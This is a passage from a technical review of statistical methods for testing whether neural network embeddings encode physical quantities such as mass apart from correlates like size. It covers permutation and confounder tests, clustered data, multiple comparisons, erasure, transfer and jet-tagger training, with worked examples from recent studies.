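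Dividing by the standard deviation of the products also protects the test when the residuals' spread depends on size. In an example from Shah and Peters, the conditional null is true, but both variables spread out more as a normally distributed nuisance variable moves away from 0. The residuals are uncorrelated, yet large ones tend to occur together. A Freedman–Lane test would wrongly reject the null about 26% of the time, because shuffling the residuals separates the large values, so the artificial scores vary too little. With the generalized covariance measure, the rate stays near 5%.

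Testing an embedding with many coordinates requires an extra step. One option is to compute T for every coordinate and compare the largest with the largest value expected under the null, using Shah and Peters's method. Another is to train a probe on half the boxes and use its predictions on the other half as x.

The test detects a relationship only if it makes the average product nonzero. Suppose an embedding records how far a box's mass is from the typical mass for its size, but not whether the box is heavier or lighter. The products would average 0, so the test would not detect the relationship, and neither would a linear probe.

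### Spisak's confounder tests

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021) proposes two tests that use only a model's predictions, the true target and the confound. Neither test requires refitting the model, so both are practical for probes that are slow to train.

The *partial confounder test* has the null hypothesis that the predictions are unrelated to the confound among cases with the same true target. For boxes, the procedure is:

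1. Collect the probe's held-out predictions of mass.
2. Estimate the distribution of size at each mass, using a flexible regression for a continuous variable or a logistic model for categories.
3. Draw rearrangements of the sizes that are plausible under this distribution, so that heavy boxes still tend to receive large sizes.
4. Compute the R² between the predictions and the real sizes, and between the predictions and each rearrangement.
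5. Take as the p-value the share of rearrangements with a more extreme R² than the real one.

The *full confounder test* instead rearranges the masses, given the sizes. It is the version that tests the conditional null, that the predictions are unrelated to mass among boxes of the same size. The table shows which hypotheses each test should reject with enough boxes.

| Embedding | Ordinary shuffling | Full confounder test | Partial confounder test |
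|---|---|---|---|
| A (size plus noise) | reject | keep | reject |
| B (mass plus noise) | reject | reject | keep |
| A and B together | reject | reject | reject |

In the last row, the best probe on A and B together relies mostly on B but gives A some weight. Its predictions therefore depend on both mass and size, so a significant partial test doesn't mean that a probe found only size.

The partial test is most useful for checking whether a confound has been removed. Spisak applied it to models that predicted autism from brain scans, where head movement in the scanner was a confound. Regressing movement out of the features raised the R² between movement and the predictions from 0.111 to 0.359 and lowered the predictions' R² with the diagnosis from 0.126 to 0.02. The regression had created a new bias in the opposite direction, which the partial test detected (p < 0.0001). Another correction,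 ComBat, reduced the R² with movement to 0.002 and left the R² with the diagnosis at 0.111.

In simulations with linear relationships and normal distributions, the partial test had at least a 94% chance of detecting a confound that accounted for about 4% of the variance in the predictions, given 1,000 samples. With 100 samples, it had a 75% to 98% chance of detecting one that accounted for about 12%. The false positive rate stayed near 5% unless the distributions were extremely skewed. Both tests depend on the distribution estimated in step 2. They make no assumption about how the predictions are distributed, which is useful because regularized models often produce predictions with unusual distributions.

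### Why every test needs an assumption

Each of these procedures can fail if its assumption is false, and no test design can remove this problem entirely. Shah and Peters prove that when the nuisance variable is continuous, a test that keeps its false positive rate at 5% under every distribution satisfying the conditional null will detect any real relationship at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random in 5% of cases.

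Suppose, as an extreme case, that the decimal places of a box's size from the tenth onwards determined both its contents and its embedding. Among boxes of exactly the same size, mass and embedding would be unrelated, because size would fix both. But no dataset contains two boxes whose sizes agree to ten decimal places, so the data would look the same as if the embedding encoded mass directly. A test that rarely rejects the hypothesis that mass and embedding are unrelated given size when it is true must therefore also rarely reject it when the embedding does encode mass directly.

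The theorem still holds when the variables are bounded or the sample is larger. It doesn't apply to the unconditional null, because ordinary shuffling controls false positives for any distribution. It also doesn't apply if the nuisance variable has only a few values, or if the analyst knows the distribution of mass at each size. In all other cases, a test works by excluding some distributions in advance, and the analyst has to judge whether excluding them is reasonable.

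| Test | What must hold | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental R² | The baseline model captures how mass depends on size | Relationships the probe cannot use |
| Freedman–Lane | The regression on size is right, and the spread of the residuals is the same at every size | Relationships the probe cannot use |
| Permutation within strata | Size hardly varies within a group | Relationships the chosen score ignores |
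| Generalized covariance measure | Regressions accurately estimate the average embedding and mass at each size | Relationships whose average product is zero |
| Full confounder test | The estimated distribution of mass at each size is right | Relationships absent from the predictions |

Smoothness is usually a safe assumption for physical data, since a change in the tenth decimal place of a box's size should not matter. The greater risk is an ordinary modelling error, such as fitting a straight line to a curve. All five tests also condition on the recorded size, so error in that measurement can produce a false positive in any of them. The conclusion is more secure if two tests with different assumptions agree.

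### Counting frames as independent samples

Most tests treat the samples as independent. Frames from one video are not, because they show the same box with the same mass and nearly the same embedding. Suppose an analyst has 400 videos of 50 frames each. If a feature of the embedding has a correlation of ρ between frames of the same video, the variance of its estimated relationship with mass grows by a factor of

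1 + (50 − 1)ρ.

At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is about 45, so the 20,000 frames are equivalent to about 440 independent ones. A test that treats all 20,000 as independent would give a significant result about 77% of the time for a feature unrelated to mass.

The analysis should treat the video as the unit at every stage. All frames of a video should go into the same fold, because otherwise the probe may predict the mass in a test frame by matching it to training frames from the same video. Permutations should exchange the masses of whole videos, and the bootstrap should resample whole videos.

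The right unit for splitting and resampling data can be larger than a single recording. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) studied networks that generate human movement from a written prompt. For one network, the main dataset had 3,000 motions with 30 recorded frames each, or 90,000 frames, but they came from only 250 prompts. Motions from one prompt resemble each other, so Ghorbani kept them in the same fold and resampled prompts in the bootstrap. In the galaxy study, some spectra matched more than one image, so Cheng and colleagues kept all images of a source on the same side of each split.

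Pairs of objects are harder to test because the pairs overlap. Guan's first dataset has 35 periods, which form 1,190 ordered pairs, and each period appears in 68 of them. Shuffling the labels of individual pairs ignores this overlap and produces labellings that no division of the timeline into phases could produce, so the p-values are probably too small. Shifting the phase boundaries and relabelling the pairs each time would be a stricter test.

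### Choosing the best layer after looking

Analysts often test every layer of a network and report the one with the highest score. If none of 24 layers encodes mass and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one layer reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Trying several targets, probes or sets of confounds further raises the chance of a false positive.

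The simplest way to avoid bias from choosing the best-scoring layer is to choose it on one set of boxes and test it on another. If data are scarce, the analyst can build the choice into the permutation test by computing the score at every layer after each shuffle and keeping only the highest. The analyst then compares the highest real score with the highest scores from the shuffles. This accounts for the correlation between layers automatically.

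The Bonferroni correction is cruder and divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 24 layers, the threshold is about 0.002. The smallest p-value possible with 50 shuffles is about 0.02, so the analyst would need at least 479 shuffles to reach the threshold.

Ghorbani reports many intervals for different targets, networks, layers and steps without correcting for multiple comparisons. Ghorbani calls the intervals descriptive and draws conclusions only from patterns that recur across networks and layers. This is reasonable for exploratory work, but without correction, a single interval that barely excludes zero is weak evidence.

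### Random directions as a baseline

To show that a mass direction is special, researchers often compare it with random directions. The comparison is misleading if the embedding varies much more along some directions than others. Suppose an embedding has 100 uncorrelated coordinates, one with variance 100 and the rest with variance 1. Deleting the first coordinate removes about half of the total variance, while deleting a random direction removes about 1% on average. If the candidate mass direction lies near the first coordinate, deleting it will remove far more variance than deleting a random direction, whether or not it encodes mass.

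A fairer baseline uses random directions along which the embeddings vary about as much as along the mass direction. In the galaxy study described earlier, deleting probe directions reduced the agreement between networks but deleting random directions did not. This result is convincing only to the extent that the random directions had similar variance to the probe directions.

The same problem arises when researchers push embeddings along a direction instead of deleting it. Natural variation differs between directions, so a push of fixed length may be tiny relative to the variation along one and enormous relative to the variation along another. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scaling each push to the standard deviation of the network's internal vectors along that direction.

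The test compared each direction with eight random ones per network. Ranking a result among eight controls can't give a p-value below 1/9, so the test instead required an effect to lie more than 3.5 standard deviations from the controls' average. Because the standard deviation comes from only eight values, this threshold corresponds to roughly p = 0.01, which is less strict than it looks. This p-value also assumes that the effects of random directions are approximately normally distributed.

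### Power when little mass is left

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real relationship. Regressing out size lowers power by removing most of the variation in mass. The table adds embedding B's incremental R² and the number of boxes needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level, for each of the three correlations between log size and log mass considered earlier.

| Correlation of size and mass | Largest possible gain | B's residual R² | B's incremental R² | Boxes needed |
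|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 0.098 | 0.33 | 0.032 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.09 | 0.0018 | 86 |

The numbers of boxes are small because B has a single coordinate that encodes mass accurately. With hundreds of coordinates, the probe must also find the right combination, which can take far more data.

The analyst should compare each incremental R² with the largest gain possible, 1 − R²(size), because a small value such as the 0.0018 in the last row might otherwise look negligible. A p-value above 0.05 could mean that the embedding holds no further information about mass or that the test was too weak to detect it. A confidence interval helps to distinguish these explanations by showing how large a gain is still consistent with the data.

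Lu and colleagues had this problem with molecular weight. Their chemistry model produces ten internal vectors before it answers, and they averaged these into one embedding for each of 200 molecules. The nuisance variables were the number of non-hydrogen atoms and the length of the molecule's text representation. Within each training fold, they regressed both variables out of the embedding and the target. They kept molecules with the same ring framework in the same fold. The table gives the results with bootstrap intervals.

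| Property | R² from size | R² with embedding | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.9838 | 0.9834 | −0.0004 (−0.0017 to 0.0004) |
| Preference for oil over water | 0.639 | 0.783 | 0.144 (0.047 to 0.258) |
| Polar surface area | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.089 (0.052 to 0.158) |
| Number of rings | 0.472 | 0.863 | 0.391 (0.301 to 0.516) |

The last three gains remained when the researchers added squares and products of the size measures, so quadratic effects of size do not explain them. The embedding therefore holds structural information beyond size.

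The interval for molecular weight is very narrow, but size left only 0.0162 of the variance unexplained. The interval's upper end, 0.0004, is about 2% of that remainder. Taken at face value, this rules out more than a trace of additional information about weight.

But the interval applies only to the fitted probes, each trained on about 160 molecules, and there is reason to doubt that they could have found such information. Lu and colleagues ran the same test on the model's initial representation of each molecule, from which it computes the ten vectors. This representation did better than the ten vectors on all three other properties and revealed functional groups more accurately. It should contain at least some of what makes one molecule heavier than another with the same number of atoms, such as a bromine atom in place of a carbon. Yet its gain for molecular weight was only 0.0001, with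 an interval from −0.0020 to 0.0019. Since the test detected no clear gain even there, it can't show that the later vectors have lost the information. For two other models, the gains were 0.0022 and 0.0012, up to 14% of the remainder, but without intervals it is hard to know whether they are real.

### Probes against a model's own estimate

Ghorbani's study includes a more informative null result. A motion diffusion model turns random noise into a movement over many steps, and at every step it also estimates the finished movement. Other researchers had found that probes on the internal layers of video models predict physical properties better than the models' inputs or outputs do, and concluded that such models "know more than they show". Ghorbani tested whether a layer predicts a property of the final movement beyond what can be predicted from the estimate. This test uses the conditional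 null, with the estimate in place of size.

A simple comparison seemed to show that the model's layers encode information missing from the estimate. One property tested was balance, measured by how far the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its speed, lies inside or outside the area supported by the feet. A fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the final balance with an R² of 0.838, compared with 0.783 for balance calculated directly from the estimate and 0.723 for a linear probe on the estimate.

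The advantage disappeared when Ghorbani chose the type and settings of every probe with equal care and allowed nonlinear probes. The earlier linear probe had not extracted all the information in the estimate. With the new probes, the estimate alone scored 0.889, the layer alone 0.863, and both together 0.889. Adding the layer to the estimate improved the score by 0.000 (interval −0.001 to 0.001).

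To check the power of the test, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in the layer that should have raised R² by only 0.005. The test detected it, with a gain of 0.013 (interval 0.009 to 0.017), so the lack of a gain from the real layer is good evidence that the layer adds almost no information about balance. The check also showed that the overall AUROC for whether the feet were off the ground was insensitive, since it was already near 0.97 and barely changed even with a planted signal four times as strong. A score that compared only motions from the same prompt at the same frame did detect the signal, and the real layer added nothing on that score either.

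This kind of check matters because the procedure could leave out the layer if that reduced validation error. In some comparisons it left out the layer in every fold, so the gain was exactly zero and had no interval. On its own, such a zero doesn't show how small a gain the test could have detected.

Adding a layer did raise R² for one property, the rate at which a jumping body falls, from 0.351 to 0.428, a gain of 0.077 (interval 0.051 to 0.107). The gain was almost the same, 0.076, in a version of the model that takes 1,000 steps instead of 50. When Ghorbani compared only motions from the same prompt at the same frame, the gain was still 0.073 for the 50-step version but fell to 0.021 for the 1,000-step version. Much of the 1,000-step version's gain may therefore have come from differences between prompts or from the timing of the jump.

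A third model, MotionDiffuse, gave a gain of 0.025, with a bootstrap interval from 0.003 to 0.047. This is significant by the usual standard. But when Ghorbani refitted the probes with different validation data and starting weights, one refit gave a gain of 0.022 and the other gave exactly 0. The interval did not include this variation between fits.

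## Experiments designed to separate mass from its correlates

The methods described so far start with data in which size and mass are correlated and then correct for the correlation. An experimenter who controls the objects can prevent the correlation. For example, one could take closed boxes of many sizes, choose a mass for each at random, and adjust the contents to match.

In such a collection, log size and log mass have a covariance of 0. Without any regression or erasure, a probe for mass then scores 0 on embedding A (size plus noise) and 0.83 on embedding B (mass plus noise). Random assignment also makes mass independent of every property of the box fixed beforehand, including properties that were measured inaccurately, such as size, or never recorded, such as colour. Mass keeps all of its variance, whereas regressing size out of the warehouse boxes left only 36%. An ordinary shuffling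 test also becomes informative, because a significant result can come only from mass or from something that mass affects.

A score of 0 in this design would show that the embedding doesn't respond to mass itself, but the embedding could still be useful for estimating the mass of ordinary boxes. A network trained on ordinary photographs may have learned that large boxes are usually heavy, so its embeddings may contain a reasonable guess of mass based on size. That guess doesn't help here because the boxes are loaded randomly.

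Most experiments of this kind use simulated objects, because astronomers cannot set the masses of galaxies and filming thousands of specially loaded boxes would be slow.

### What the input can reveal

Randomizing mass is useful only if the input still contains information about it. A photograph of a closed box with random contents contains no such information, so a null result from photographs would not be evidence about the network.

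Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, make the same argument formally for velocity. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the embedding of the next video frame from the current embedding and an action. If a renderer adds no motion blur, a frame depends only on where the objects are. Writing q for the positions, g for the renderer and E for the encoder, the embedding is

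z = E(g(q)).

Two scenes with the same positions but different velocities therefore have the same embedding, regardless of the encoder's size. Given the positions, the embedding provides no further information about velocity, so the conditional null from the previous section is true by construction.

Zhang and colleagues tested four published versions of LeWM, a JEPA, each trained for a different simulated task. Probes on single frames recovered positions with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, but every velocity probe scored slightly below 0. For one task, they also started pairs of simulations from the same positions with opposite velocities. The true paths moved more than 230 pixels apart within six seconds. The model's predicted paths separated by less than 1% as much, and it predicted the direction of motion correctly 47.5% of the time, which is about chance.

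Probes on three consecutive frames also scored below 0. The argument does not apply to this result, because three frames do show velocity, and a linear probe could estimate it by subtracting the position in one frame from the position in the next. Perhaps the errors in the decoded positions were larger than the small movement between frames.

Probing for a quantity that the input cannot contain is also a way to check the analysis. Position alone predicted at most 8% of the variance in velocity in these tasks, so a single-frame probe that scored much higher would point to a mistake. Early on, Zhang and colleagues put neighbouring frames from the same episode in both the training and test sets, and their velocity probes reached a spurious R² of about 0.86.

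Motion may still reveal only a combination of mass and something else. An object of mass m and charge q in an electric field E accelerates at

a = qE/m.

Doubling both the mass and the charge leaves the path unchanged, so the path determines only the ratio q/m and neither quantity alone. A probe for mass can still score well. Suppose the experimenter draws log mass and log charge independently, each with variance 1. The log of the ratio, log q − log m, then has variance 2 and covariance −1 with log mass. A probe that uses only this ratio therefore reaches an R² of 1/2 for log mass, and the same for log charge.

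Adding a second experiment that depends on mass in a different way can separate mass from its correlates. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) simulates charged objects in two experiments. One places the object in an electric field, and the other makes it collide with a heavier, uncharged object, so that the outcome depends on mass alone. A neural network compresses the observations into a few numbers and predicts the path in either experiment. A separate part of the network receives only the choice of experiment and sets how much noise to add to each number. Training favours adding noise to any number that the prediction doesn't need.

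With two numbers available, the network used one for the collision and the other for the field. The first depended only on mass, and the second depended on the charge-to-mass ratio, q/m, rather than on charge alone. Storing charge itself would have been less efficient, because the network would then have needed both numbers to predict the path in the field. Isolating charge would have required an experiment whose outcome depends on charge alone, such as measuring the electric force on an object held still.

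Muñoz-Gil and colleagues then added a magnetic field that the experimenter did not control. Both paths now depended on mass and charge, and as the field became stronger, both numbers gradually became mixtures of mass and charge. The researchers also prove a general result for representations that store no more than each experiment requires. If several experiments depend on the same quantity, every such representation keeps that quantity separate from the rest, but quantities the experiments do not share can remain mixed.

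### Striking boxes of unknown mass

*CALIPER*, the puck-and-box study by Mehta and Baviskar, applies both ideas to video networks. It samples mass and friction independently of appearance, so only motion can reveal them. The choice of motion also matters. The spheres that Mehta and Baviskar tried travelled 5.6 times as far as boxes, and friction barely affected the distance because they rolled.

Each of the 2,000 episodes has three video clips of the same box. In the two calibration clips, a puck strikes the box at 0.45 and 0.75 metres per second, and the video shows the whole slide. The third clip, called the query, stops at the moment of contact. A ridge regression takes the clips' embeddings and the speed of the third strike, and predicts the logarithm of how far the box will slide.

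As a control, Mehta and Baviskar replaced the calibration clips with clips of another box. If the regression had been using something other than the box's own history, its predictions would have been just as accurate after the swap.

The test used two scenes. The clean scene has a fixed camera, fixed lighting and an otherwise empty table. In the varied scene, the camera position, lighting, floor colour and two distracting objects change with every clip. The results table gives the R² with the correct calibration clips. Its last column gives the median distance by which the box missed its target in the varied scene, using a strike speed calculated from the regression.

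| Representation | Clean scene | Varied scene | Median miss (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (trained on video) | 0.995 | 0.974 | 4.0 |
| VideoMAE (trained on video) | 0.994 | 0.912 | 7.1 |
| VC-1 (processes single frames) | 0.985 | 0.712 | 13.2 |
| R3M (processes single frames) | 0.990 | 0.703 | 12.7 |
| DINOv2 (processes single frames) | 0.980 | 0.673 | 13.5 |
| Network with random weights | 0.977 | 0.476 | 19.6 |
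| Differences between frames | 0.996 | 0.944 | 5.7 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 8.5 |

Strike speed alone gives an R² of 0.524 in the clean scene and 0.514 in the varied one. Swapping the calibration clips reduced the R² of every representation to about the same level in both scenes, so the regression had been using the history of the particular box.

All eight networks score within 0.020 of one another on the clean scene, so it cannot be used to rank them. With a fixed camera, each position of the box corresponds to fixed pixels, so a linear readout can measure the slide from the pixels or from almost any transformation of them. When the camera moves between clips, the same pixels no longer correspond to the same place, and the scores span a range of 0.498. The network with random weights does no better than a prediction that ignores the box, and its median error of 19.6 mm is close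 to the 19.0 mm obtained from speed alone.

V-JEPA 2 provides the strongest evidence that training helped, but even its lead is small. Differences between frames scored 0.944, higher than every trained network except V-JEPA 2, and Mehta and Baviskar advise against interpreting gaps of a few hundredths. They suspect that the camera moved too little to make this simple method fail. V-JEPA 2's lead over frame differences was larger when the regression had only 75 training episodes (0.716 against 0.595), which makes the lead less likely to be due to chance.

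Success at this task doesn't require knowing the mass. In a simple model of the collision, a puck of mass M and speed v sends the box off at a speed proportional to vM/(M + m). The stopping distance is again proportional to that speed squared divided by the friction coefficient, so

log distance = 2 log v + K,

where K depends on the mass and friction of the box but not on the speed of the strike. One calibration slide is enough to determine K, and K is all the prediction needs. The second slide only makes the estimate more precise. The full clips do contain enough to separate mass from friction, because mass determines how fast the box leaves the puck and friction determines how quickly it slows down.

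Mehta and Baviskar similarly think, based on their results, that the regression relies on how far the box slid rather than on its mass and friction separately. In the simulator's records, the true calibration distances predicted the third slide with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.988 for the true mass and friction. The spread of 0.498 between representations therefore reflects differences in how well they preserve the slide distance when the view changes.

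### Erasing mass in the two scenes

Mehta and Baviskar also used iterative nullspace projection to erase mass from each representation, then refitted the regression. The table shows how much R² changed. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered R² by at most 0.006.

| Representation | Change in clean scene | Change in varied scene |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | −0.219 | −0.333 |
| VideoMAE | −0.150 | −0.403 |
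| R3M | −0.004 | −0.208 |
| Random weights | −0.025 | 0.000 |
| Frame differences | −0.306 | −0.373 |
| Raw pixels | −0.001 | −0.350 |

Linear probes could read mass from raw pixels with an R² of 0.983 in the clean scene, yet erasing it there caused almost no loss. Mehta and Baviskar attribute this to redundancy. Under a fixed camera, the pixels record the box's position in every sampled frame, so the slide can still be recovered from other directions after some are deleted. Frame differences concentrate the same information in fewer directions and lose more. In the varied scene, the pixels lack this redundancy, so erasure causes a substantial loss.

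Redundancy is a plausible explanation, but it implies that the erasure in the clean scene was incomplete. The procedure was meant to continue until no linear probe could predict mass. By the zero-covariance theorem behind LEACE, no linear readout of the erased pixels could then correlate with mass. Mass should explain roughly a quarter of the variance in log distance, since speed explains 52% and the formula above implies that friction explains about 22% if speeds and frictions were spread evenly over their ranges. A complete erasure should therefore have lowered the R² by about 0.25. The predictions stayed almost perfect, so they must still have tracked mass, and a probe could have recovered mass from them.

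In the varied scene, the procedure seems to have removed too much. The loss of 0.350 is larger than the share due to mass and leaves raw pixels with an R² of about 0.51, the same as speed alone. The projections probably also removed friction's contribution, as can happen when a method deletes the weights of a probe that relies on correlated features.

The figures of 0.001 and 0.350 therefore shouldn't be read as measures of how much the prediction depends on mass. They do support Mehta and Baviskar's more cautious conclusion that a high probe score doesn't predict how much an erasure will harm performance. A single LEACE projection would avoid both incomplete and excessive erasure.

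Mehta and Baviskar acknowledge several limits. The simulation covers only rigid boxes and one collision per clip. A linear readout from a frozen encoder may underestimate what a network could do after further training or with its own prediction module. The varied scene also needed a wider camera view, which made the boxes look smaller, so the drop in scores cannot be attributed to a single cause. Linear erasure can miss nonlinear information that the network uses.

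The simulation also redrew episodes in which the box slid less than 12 mm or more than 28 cm. Selecting on slide distance may have made mass and friction slightly correlated, which is the common-effect error described earlier. Appearance should remain independent of both, because it doesn't affect how far the box slides.

Altering a physical property can test a representation only if it also changes the outcome. Mehta and Baviskar checked their earlier benchmark, which altered one property at a time, such as mass or friction, and compared the embeddings. In 13 of its 20 combinations of task and property, the alteration had practically no effect on the simulated outcome. In two of the tasks the object was in free fall, which neither mass nor friction affects. They recommend simulating every alteration before involving any network, and publishing the size of its effect.

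### Baselines for the network and its input

A network with random weights shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the input without any training. The comparison is fair only if both networks receive the same processing. In the clean scene, Mehta and Baviskar averaged each network's embeddings over the frames of a clip, and the friction probe scored 0.361 on the random network, 0.390 on VC-1 and 0.291 on DINOv2. When they joined the embeddings end to end in frame order instead, the scores rose to 0.672, 0.633 and 0.451. The random network moved ahead of VC-1, although its predictions of the slide did not change.

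An untrained baseline can also expose software errors. In the code for an earlier benchmark, two programs silently substituted random weights when a trained network failed to load, so one column of results attributed to a physics-aware model actually came from random features.

Comparing a probe on a network's activations with one on its input tests whether the network has made the quantity easier to read. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for three video diffusion models. They simulated 200 videos for each of three situations (a rolling ball, colliding balls and a projectile), added noise to the compressed videos, and passed them through the models. They then fitted ridge probes to the models' activations and to the noisy input, which also included a clean first frame.

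At the highest noise level, where the noise had 10,000 times the power of the signal, probes could recover the rolling ball's speed and direction from the internal vectors but performed at chance on the input. For gravity and launch angle, R² was 0.40 to 0.69 higher for probes on the internal vectors than for those on the input, even at the lowest noise level.

The models make the physical information linearly readable, which is a more exact description than Kneifl and colleagues' conclusion that the models construct it during the computation. A network cannot add information about a particular video that its input lacks, just as an encoder cannot recover velocity from a still frame. The linear baseline missed any information that the input held in a nonlinear form. A nonlinear probe on the input would be a stricter comparison, and a similar change in Ghorbani's study of motion models eliminated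 most of the internal layers' apparent advantage.

Kneifl and colleagues also tested whether the information was located at the object. Each internal vector corresponds to a patch of the video, so they averaged the vectors in a disc around the ball and compared the result with three alternatives:

- the average over the whole video
- a decoy disc of the same size that followed a mirror image of the ball's path
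- a decoy disc that stayed at the mirror image of the ball's starting position

The disc around the ball scored better than the whole video, although it contained only 1–2% of the patches. The moving decoy never covered the ball but still retained some information about direction. The researchers used the true path to place it, and internal vectors can encode where in the frame they come from, so the choice of patches may itself have revealed the path. The disc around the ball has the same advantage, so the gap between its score and the moving decoy's is better evidence than its score alone. Scores dropped sharply for the stationary decoy, which does not follow the path.

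### Frozen and fine-tuned networks

All these baselines assume that the network stays frozen. Some researchers instead fine-tune the network to predict the physical quantity and treat success as evidence of what it had already learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning changes what the researcher is trying to measure.

One study tested whether a transformer trained to predict the orbits of planets encoded the gravitational force on each planet. The tests used 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true force.

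| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the layers that had changed most, while the masses were as readable as before. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had encoded the force and that fine-tuning destroyed the encoding.

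The fine-tuning data could also explain part of the gap. Every star in them had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range. Fine-tuning on a single mass does not require a model to learn how force depends on the star's mass, and the model could fail on new stars for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to fit the linear probe and fine-tune the network on the same orbits.

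Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have encoded a quantity better than it did. In a supernova simulation that the networks predicted poorly, a frozen probe's predictions of internal energy had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true values. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, most of which must reflect what the network learned during fine-tuning. A frozen probe is therefore a better test of what a network encoded beforehand, although it can miss quantities encoded nonlinearly.

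### Transfer between situations

An experimenter who can't randomize every correlate can fit the probe in one situation and test it in another where the correlates behave differently. Take the probe for embedding A from the warehouse, which predicts log mass as 0.67A. On the randomly loaded boxes, its predictions are unrelated to mass but still vary, so the R² falls from 0.53 to

1 − (1 + 0.67² × 1.2) ≈ −0.53.

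The probe for embedding B scores 0.83 in both places.

Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, used functional MRI to record brain activity while people watched videos of objects interacting in ways that indicated their mass. The researchers decoded mass from regions that earlier work had linked to intuitive physics. The decoding generalized across changes in scenario, material, friction and the amount of motion in the video.

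Each of these changes weakens a different alternative explanation. A decoder that had learned what heavy materials look like should fail on a new material, and one that had learned how far objects slide should fail when the friction changes. The result is good evidence that these regions contain a signal related to mass in several situations, but it doesn't settle where the brain first computes mass. Fairchild and Snow (2020), in *How the brain represents mass*, describe that question as still open, partly because a 2014 study had found information about an object's weight in visual areas involved in object recognition.

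Transfer is most convincing when a likely confound's correlation with mass changes sign between the two situations. For example, a heavy box slides less than a light one when a puck hits it, but sinks deeper when it lands on a cushion. A probe that had learned to associate little movement with heaviness would mistake heavy boxes for light ones on the cushion. If the confound has the same relation to mass in both situations, transfer can't reveal it, and neither can testing on held-out boxes from the first situation.

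A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the new situation may shift or rescale all the embeddings, making the predictions wrong by a constant amount even though they still put the objects in the right order. A probe can then have an R² far below 0, as Kutluozen and colleagues found with cartoon styles. Reporting the correlation as well as the R² helps, as does refitting only the probe's constant and overall scale on a few examples from the new situation.

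Kneifl and colleagues found that their probes transferred to new backgrounds, camera angles and object shapes, such as a can instead of the ball, but they described the extrapolation as incomplete.

### Jet taggers trained on many masses

Researchers can also break a correlation in the training data. In particle physics, they usually want a tagger's output to be independent of jet mass, so mass is the nuisance variable. Physicists search for a new particle by looking for a peak in the masses of the jets that a tagger selects. If the tagger's only training signal were Higgs bosons, which have a mass of 125 GeV, it could learn to favour any jet near that mass, and the background jets it selected would also form a peak there.

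*Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) compares two solutions that the CMS experiment at CERN has tried. An early tagger, DeepAK8-MD, used adversarial training. A second network learned to predict the jet's mass from the tagger, and training penalized the tagger when those predictions were accurate. Two later taggers, ParticleNet-MD and DeepDoubleX, instead trained on simulated particles with many masses. Physicists weighted the jets so that signal and background had the same mass distribution and could not be distinguished by mass alone.

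*Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons decaying to a pair of W bosons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) applies the same approach to ParT, a newer tagger for Higgs bosons that decay into two W bosons. The simulated Higgs-like particles had masses from 15 to 250 GeV. Varying this mass alone would have made light and heavy particles decay differently, because whether the W bosons can have their normal mass depends on how heavy the Higgs-like particle is. The physicists therefore scaled the W mass in proportion, which kept the decay pattern similar across the range.

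Equal mass distributions don't guarantee an output independent of mass, because signal may be easier to recognize at some masses than at others. The collaboration therefore compared the masses of background jets before and after selection, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. ParT consistently had a lower distance than DeepAK8-MD, although some discrepancies remained at the extremes. It also selected fewer background jets at the same signal efficiency, in some cases about a tenth as many.

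The improvement can't all be credited to the training masses, because ParT also has a different architecture, more than four times as many parameters, and more training jets. The collaboration does report the practical advantage that the tagger no longer has to satisfy two competing objectives.

The method works only within the range of masses used in training. In a search for heavier particles, the tagger's efficiency above 250 GeV was about a third of its efficiency within that range.

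Removing mass as a cue for classification doesn't remove it from the embedding. ParT also learns to estimate each jet's mass, using the same internal layers it uses for classification. A linear probe on those layers would probably predict mass well, even though ParT's classification hardly depends on mass.

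## Whether the model uses the direction

A network can encode a quantity without using it, as the example of ParT and jet mass suggests. A probe can't show whether the network uses the quantity, because probing doesn't involve the network's output.

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, separates three claims that researchers often conflate:

- A quantity is *readable* if a linear probe can predict it from the embedding.
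- It is *prominent* if it dominates the main directions that an analyst finds without using labels.
- It is *steerable* if moving the embedding along some direction changes the quantity in the output without spoiling the rest of the output.

Suppose an embedding has the coordinates 10b, m and c, where b is log brightness, m is log mass and c is log size, and the network draws a box using only b and c. Mass can be read exactly from the second coordinate, but that coordinate accounts for only about 1% of the embedding's variance, and changing it has no effect on the box.

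### Deleting a quantity and steering along it

One way to test whether a network uses a quantity is amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues named in 2021. Ghorbani describes it as removing a property and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.

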